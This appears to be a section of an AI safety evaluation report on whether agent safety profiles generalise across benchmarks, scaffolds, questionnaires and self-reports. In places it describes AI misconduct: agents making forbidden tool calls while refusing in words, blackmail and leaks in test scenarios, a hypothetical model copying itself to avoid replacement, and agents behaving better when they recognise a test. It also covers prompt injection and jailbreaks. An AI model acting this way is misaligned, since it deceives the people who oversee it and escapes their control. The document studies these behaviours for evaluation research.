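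## Checking the profile against behaviour outside the test

A profile can recur on reruns, fit a statistical model and pass tests of invariance, yet describe only how agents behave in one kind of test. To check whether it applies more widely, testers compare it with other evidence about the same agents. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same tendency give similar results. Discriminant validity means that results are less similar between tests of different tendencies. Predictive validity means that scores predict behaviour not used to calculate them.

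### Two causes, each tested in two ways

The multitrait-multimethod table, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied to chat benchmarks, checks convergent and discriminant validity together. Suppose a tester measures violations caused by planted instructions and violations caused by harmful requests. Each cause has an email test scored by fixed rules and a coding test scored by a language-model judge, and every agent takes all four tests. The table shows invented correlations across agents, with each test's reliability in brackets.

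| | Planted, email | Request, email | Planted, code | Request, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, email | (0.90) | | | |
| Request, email | 0.45 | (0.88) | | |
| Planted, code | 0.65 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Request, code | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | (0.90) |

Two tests of the same cause, one using email and the other code, correlate at 0.65 or 0.60. Tests of different causes in the same setting correlate at only 0.45 or 0.40. We would expect this pattern if the two causes reflect separate tendencies. Tests that differ in both cause and setting correlate at 0.25 or 0.20, so sharing a setting and a scoring method adds about 0.2 to the correlation.

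If tests of the same cause correlated at 0.3 and tests in the same setting at 0.7, the scores would mostly reflect how agents handle particular settings, such as email or code. If every correlation were about 0.8, agents would differ mainly in how high they score overall, and separate scores for each cause would add little information.

### Four agent benchmarks, different rankings

The closest published check of this kind on agents is *Safety, or Just Capability?*, whose apparent trade-off between two tests disappeared when the sample grew from seven models to 18. It covers up to 22 models released in 2024–25 and four benchmarks:

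- R-Judge asks a model to label stored records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent plants instructions in the results that tools return.
- AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks with several steps.
- AgentDojo also plants instructions, in a simulated workplace chat system.

Eighteen models had scores on the first three benchmarks, but only five had AgentDojo scores. These are some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is safer. The R-Judge column gives the share of harmless records that the model classified as harmless.

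| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but the worst R-Judge score, so a company that chose it based on AgentHarm could easily have rejected it based on R-Judge.

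Llama's odd record may be partly due to weakness at the tasks. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a small model can score well because it lacks the skill to complete the tasks. On InjecAgent, Llama produced usable output in only 116 of 300 cases, and its score of 0.32 is based on those cases alone. The score would be 0.12 if every unusable output counted as a successful attack, or 0.74 if every one counted as safe.

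InjecAgent tests planted instructions and AgentHarm tests harmful requests, two of the causes defined in this report. Across 19 models, the rank correlation between their scores was −0.33, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.68 to +0.15, so a single strong tendency is unlikely to drive both. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, and a low correlation is unsurprising when both cause and method differ. AgentDojo tests planted instructions by a different method from InjecAgent, so comparing the two could have shown whether scores for the same cause agree across methods, but five models are too few to estimate a correlation.

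The researchers also analysed the models' ranks for a common factor behind the three safety scores and two measures of general knowledge, but found none that stood out from random data. This is a reason not to combine the benchmarks into one score. It does not prove that they have nothing in common, because an analysis of 18 models and five measures could miss a moderate common factor.

R-Judge's official score has a more basic fault, which is that a program can outscore some models by calling every record unsafe. The score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.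 o3-mini, which recognised 97% of harmless records, scored only 0.70.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that a smaller check in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, with 12 models and four benchmarks, also found low agreement. The two studies share three benchmarks, so the smaller check partly repeats the same comparison. Its result still makes it less likely that the rankings differed because of an unlucky choice of models.

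### Predicting three outside behaviours

The audit then compared the benchmarks with three behaviours that none of them measures: succeeding at customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios where a model had a motive for them, and refusing harmful chat requests wrapped in jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training).

More capable models might do better on everything, so the researchers adjusted for general knowledge. They ranked the models on each measure, removed the part of each ranking that the knowledge tests predicted, and correlated what was left. The top row of this table gives the unadjusted correlations.

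| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Of the nine adjusted correlations, only the +0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test was clearly different from zero. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, AgentHarm through an agent's actions and the jailbreak test through chat responses, so the correlation is convergent evidence that they share a cause. AgentHarm's correlation with the blackmail scenarios, in which nobody asks for harm, was only +0.13. A tendency specific to harmful requests would produce this pattern.

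The evidence for that contrast is weaker than the two correlations suggest. When the researchers resampled developers, the 95% interval ran from +0.17 to +0.97 for the jailbreak correlation and from −0.39 to +0.59 for the blackmail one. The interval for the difference between them touched zero. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score, and if both had scored 0.90, the jailbreak correlation would fall to +0.46 and its interval would include zero. A shared judge is a less likely explanation for the jailbreak correlation, which was +0.67 when the researchers replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate from a different developer's judge.

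General knowledge was a poor guide to safety. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when the researchers added newer models, for a total of 40. o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V3 had similar knowledge scores but avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. The earlier calculation of effective sample sizes showed that large differences between developers remained after adjusting for knowledge. The relationship also changed direction within developers. Among five Qwen models, the more knowledgeable ones resisted jailbreaks better (+0.80) but avoided blackmail and leaks less (−0.90), although correlations this large can arise by chance with only five models. Knowledge tests also leave out planning and tool use, so even after the adjustment, developers may still differ in the abilities that agents need.

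The audit ran each model once per benchmark, and its later stages were planned after the earlier results were known. The behaviours used to check the profile were also measured with tests, so they show whether results on one test predict results on another. None of these tests measures harm in real use.

### The argument against questionnaires

The +0.72 links an agent test with a chat test, so chat responses can carry some information about agents. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Edward James Young argue that one common kind of chat test carries very little. These tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do or which action is right. One item casts the model as a babysitter and lets it choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. The argument has four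 premises:

1. A safety score from a questionnaire is a claim about how systems built on the model will behave in use.
2. The claim holds only if the answers carry over from the bare model to agents with scaffolds, and from the situations described to the wide range of real ones.
3. Agents differ from models that answer questionnaires in what they read, what they can do, how long they interact and how they process information. Each difference can change behaviour.
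4. Answers could still be accurate if the model processed a description just as it would the real situation, or if it knew how it would act and reported this honestly. Neither is likely.

They conclude that questionnaire answers are not evidence of an agent's safety unless someone shows that they predict its behaviour.

Because of its first premise, the argument doesn't apply to questionnaires meant only to measure how well models predict people's moral judgements.

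An example in the paper illustrates the third premise. In a questionnaire, a model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it will. An agent in that position would get a stream of lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, a file listing and a cheerful email about the new version. It would have to work out for itself that it was under threat and that it could copy itself.

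This premise shows that behaviour changes, but not that comparisons between agents fail. If tools raised every agent's violation rate by 30 points, questionnaires would give the wrong rates but still rank the agents correctly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young themselves call this an open empirical question.

The fourth premise is also uncertain. The paper cites experiments in which models trained to write insecure code could describe this tendency without being trained to do so. The successes so far involve simple behaviours, and predicting one's own actions over a long task is much harder.

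Questionnaires are cheap to run and easy to score. They may be valid for narrow risks in chat, where answering is the behaviour of interest. They could also be used to test agents if they prove valid there. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest training models to have a known dangerous tendency, then checking whether a test detects it across scaffolds and situations. Adding context might improve the items. In one study of people that they cite, the less context a hypothetical moral problem gave, the further people's answers were from their real choices.

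### Refusing in words, acting through tools

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether the words of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, match their actions. They gave the models mock tools in settings such as pharmacy, law and finance, then asked for data that the rules protected. A fixed program recorded forbidden tool calls, and a separate text search checked whether the final message contained a refusal.

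Even when the system prompt stressed safety, agents made a forbidden call and then refused in words in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. Some may have looked up the data and then decided not to share it, which is less serious than a leak but still breaks the rule.

A refusal was also weaker evidence of safe behaviour for some models than for others. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs where it refused in its final message, compared with 7% for Claude. Scores based only on the final message would therefore not be comparable across models, a problem similar to a lack of measurement invariance in a test.

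Under a neutral prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Among runs with at least one tool call, the rates for all six models fell within a narrower range, 11% to 24%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage came mostly from avoiding tools. But making no call can be the right response to a forbidden request, and the second comparison excludes those responses, so the narrower range doesn't show that the six models are equally safe.

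The study's results by setting give some evidence that the models' profiles differ in shape. The paper's figures show that the order of difficulty varied between models, although the paper describes it as the same for all of them. Infrastructure work was Claude's worst setting, at 49% safe, and one of GPT-5.2's better ones, at 38%. By the formula for profile shape, GPT-5.2 was 22 points safer there than predicted from its own average and the setting's average, and Claude was 16 points less safe than predicted. These are differences between kinds of task under one kind of request, so they show how easily the effect of a task can be mistaken for the effect of a particular cause of unsafe behaviour.

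Cartagena and Teixeira also sorted unsafe runs by how the model failed:

- In 87% of Claude's unsafe runs, its reasoning identified the risk and it acted anyway. In a separate run with enforcement software switched on, it recognised a manipulative role-play prompt, resolved to follow security practice, then tried to read four production credentials because it expected the tools' access controls to stop anything improper. The software blocked the attempt.
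- In 48% of GPT-5.2's, it refused or added disclaimers while making the forbidden call.
- In 39% of DeepSeek's, it complied without any sign of resistance.

These patterns could be useful to an engineer, but they come from a keyword search whose accuracy nobody has measured. Claude and DeepSeek were also the only models that exposed their reasoning, so the search had more chances to find acknowledged risks in their records.

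*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* allows a direct comparison of profiles with and without tools, though only for two old models. The text columns show how often a model gave advice that broke the transfer policy, and the tool columns show how often it attempted or completed a prohibited transfer.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 70B, text | Llama 3.1 70B, tools | Mistral 7B, text | Mistral 7B, tools |
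|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added pressure | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous request | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Llama looked safer in the text test, but with tools Mistral had the lower violation rate in four of the five conditions. Mistral's greatest weakness, ambiguous requests, also didn't show in its text results. The models' order changed as well as their level of safety, and the argument against questionnaires depends on such changes in order. However, two models are too few to establish how often these reversals happen, and the text test used direct requests instead of hypothetical questions. Together with the jailbreak result, the evidence suggests that chat tests can sometimes help rank agents on a closely matched cause of unsafe behaviour but are a poor basis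 for a whole profile.

### When self-reports help

A model can also answer questions about its own character consistently just because it has a habit of answering that way. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduced 300 items about behaviours typical of language models, such as refusing too often. The resulting scales had reliabilities of at least 0.93, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the same models' responses was 0.09. For guardedness the correlation was −0.14, although human raters and language-model judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded (0.63).

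*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely explanation. In eight open models, two questionnaires on the same values or traits gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.74 to 0.77. Correlations between the questionnaire results and the probabilities that the models assigned to realistic replies were only 0.11 to 0.31. The answers became less consistent when the researchers reworded items to hide what each one measured, so some of the original consistency came from models recognising an item's purpose and giving the socially desirable answer.

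Self-reports can predict behaviour better under narrow conditions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 chat models about their intentions or attitudes towards a specific task, then gave them the task in the same conversation. The average correlation between answers and behaviour, excluding a test of implicit bias, was 0.40, while broad personality scores predicted almost nothing. But when the questions and the task were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation. The correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty.

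A deployed agent rarely fills in a questionnaire before starting work, so the relevant test is whether its self-reports match its behaviour in separate conversations. If self-reports have already passed this test for a particular behaviour, they may be a quick first screen for it, but testers should not use them to fill gaps in a profile.

### When an agent recognises the test

All these comparisons assume that an agent behaves in tests as it would in use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that recent models can often tell records of evaluations from other records, and that awareness of a test can change what they do. In an invented example, an agent breaks rules in 20% of real episodes for each cause, but in only 2% of episodes it recognises as tests, and it recognises some kinds of test more easily than others.

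| Cause | Tests it recognises | Violation rate in tests | Violation rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 90% | 3.8% | 20% |
| Harmful request | 50% | 11.0% | 20% |
| Task pressure | 10% | 18.2% | 20% |

The first figure is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%. The tester would report that the agent resists planted instructions well but gives in to pressure, although it shows no such pattern in use. The false pattern would recur on reruns, and on new tasks and scaffolds, as long as those tests were equally recognisable. High reliability would then reflect how stable the clues that reveal a test are. An agent that recognised every test would have a low, flat profile, and person-fit statistics would probably not flag it because it would be cautious on every item.

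More tests of the same kind can't show whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Testers can vary the clues that something is a test, for example by replacing obviously fictional company names and suspiciously tidy folders, and see whether violation rates change. They can also hide harmless decoys in an agent's ordinary work, as companies do when they send staff fake phishing emails. If an agent obeys 4% of planted instructions in the laboratory but 15% of decoys at work, its test profile doesn't describe its behaviour in use. This comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally difficult.

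### Predicting new tasks and a new scaffold

A tester can check a profile by using it to make predictions that could turn out wrong. The tester should first fix each agent's level and shape from the original test and publish them. Someone else should then write new tasks for every cause, without reusing templates, and run the same models on them in a scaffold that the original test didn't use.

The tester makes two predictions for each agent and cause:

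level-only prediction = agent's average + cause's average − grand average

profile prediction = level-only prediction + G(shape) × shape value

Part of any measured pattern is error, so the tester shrinks the shape using the generalizability coefficient, G(shape). This coefficient was about 0.5 for new kinds of task in the financial benchmark analysed earlier. New tasks may be harder for every agent, so the tester should calculate the average for each cause from the other agents' results on the new tasks and use these averages in both predictions.

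Agent A in the report's first table had violation rates of 30%, 5% and 10%. The percentages below are the predicted rates if the averages for each cause stay the same, along with some invented results.

| | Planted instruction | Harmful request | Task pressure | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | 20 | 10 | 15 | 24 |
| Profile with full shape | 30 | 5 | 10 | 54 |
| Profile with half the shape | 25 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
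| New result | 24 | 8 | 13 | |

Agent A's pattern recurred in a weaker form. A tester who used the original rates unadjusted would have predicted its behaviour less accurately than one who ignored the pattern altogether.

Testing one agent isn't enough, because distinguishing a true rate of 25% from a predicted 20% takes about 530 independent episodes for that agent and cause alone. The tester should add up the prediction errors across all agents and causes, then resample whole developer families to see whether the profile's advantage could be due to chance. A third set of predictions, based on the average profile of each developer's other agents, would show whether measuring the individual agent was worth the effort.

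If the tester changes the tasks and the scaffold at once, it is hard to tell which change caused a failure, so the tester should also run the new tasks in the old scaffold and the old tasks in the new one. If the profile beats the level-only prediction on new tasks but not when the scaffold changes, the shape is specific to that combination of model and scaffold. A company that switches scaffolds would have to measure the shape again.
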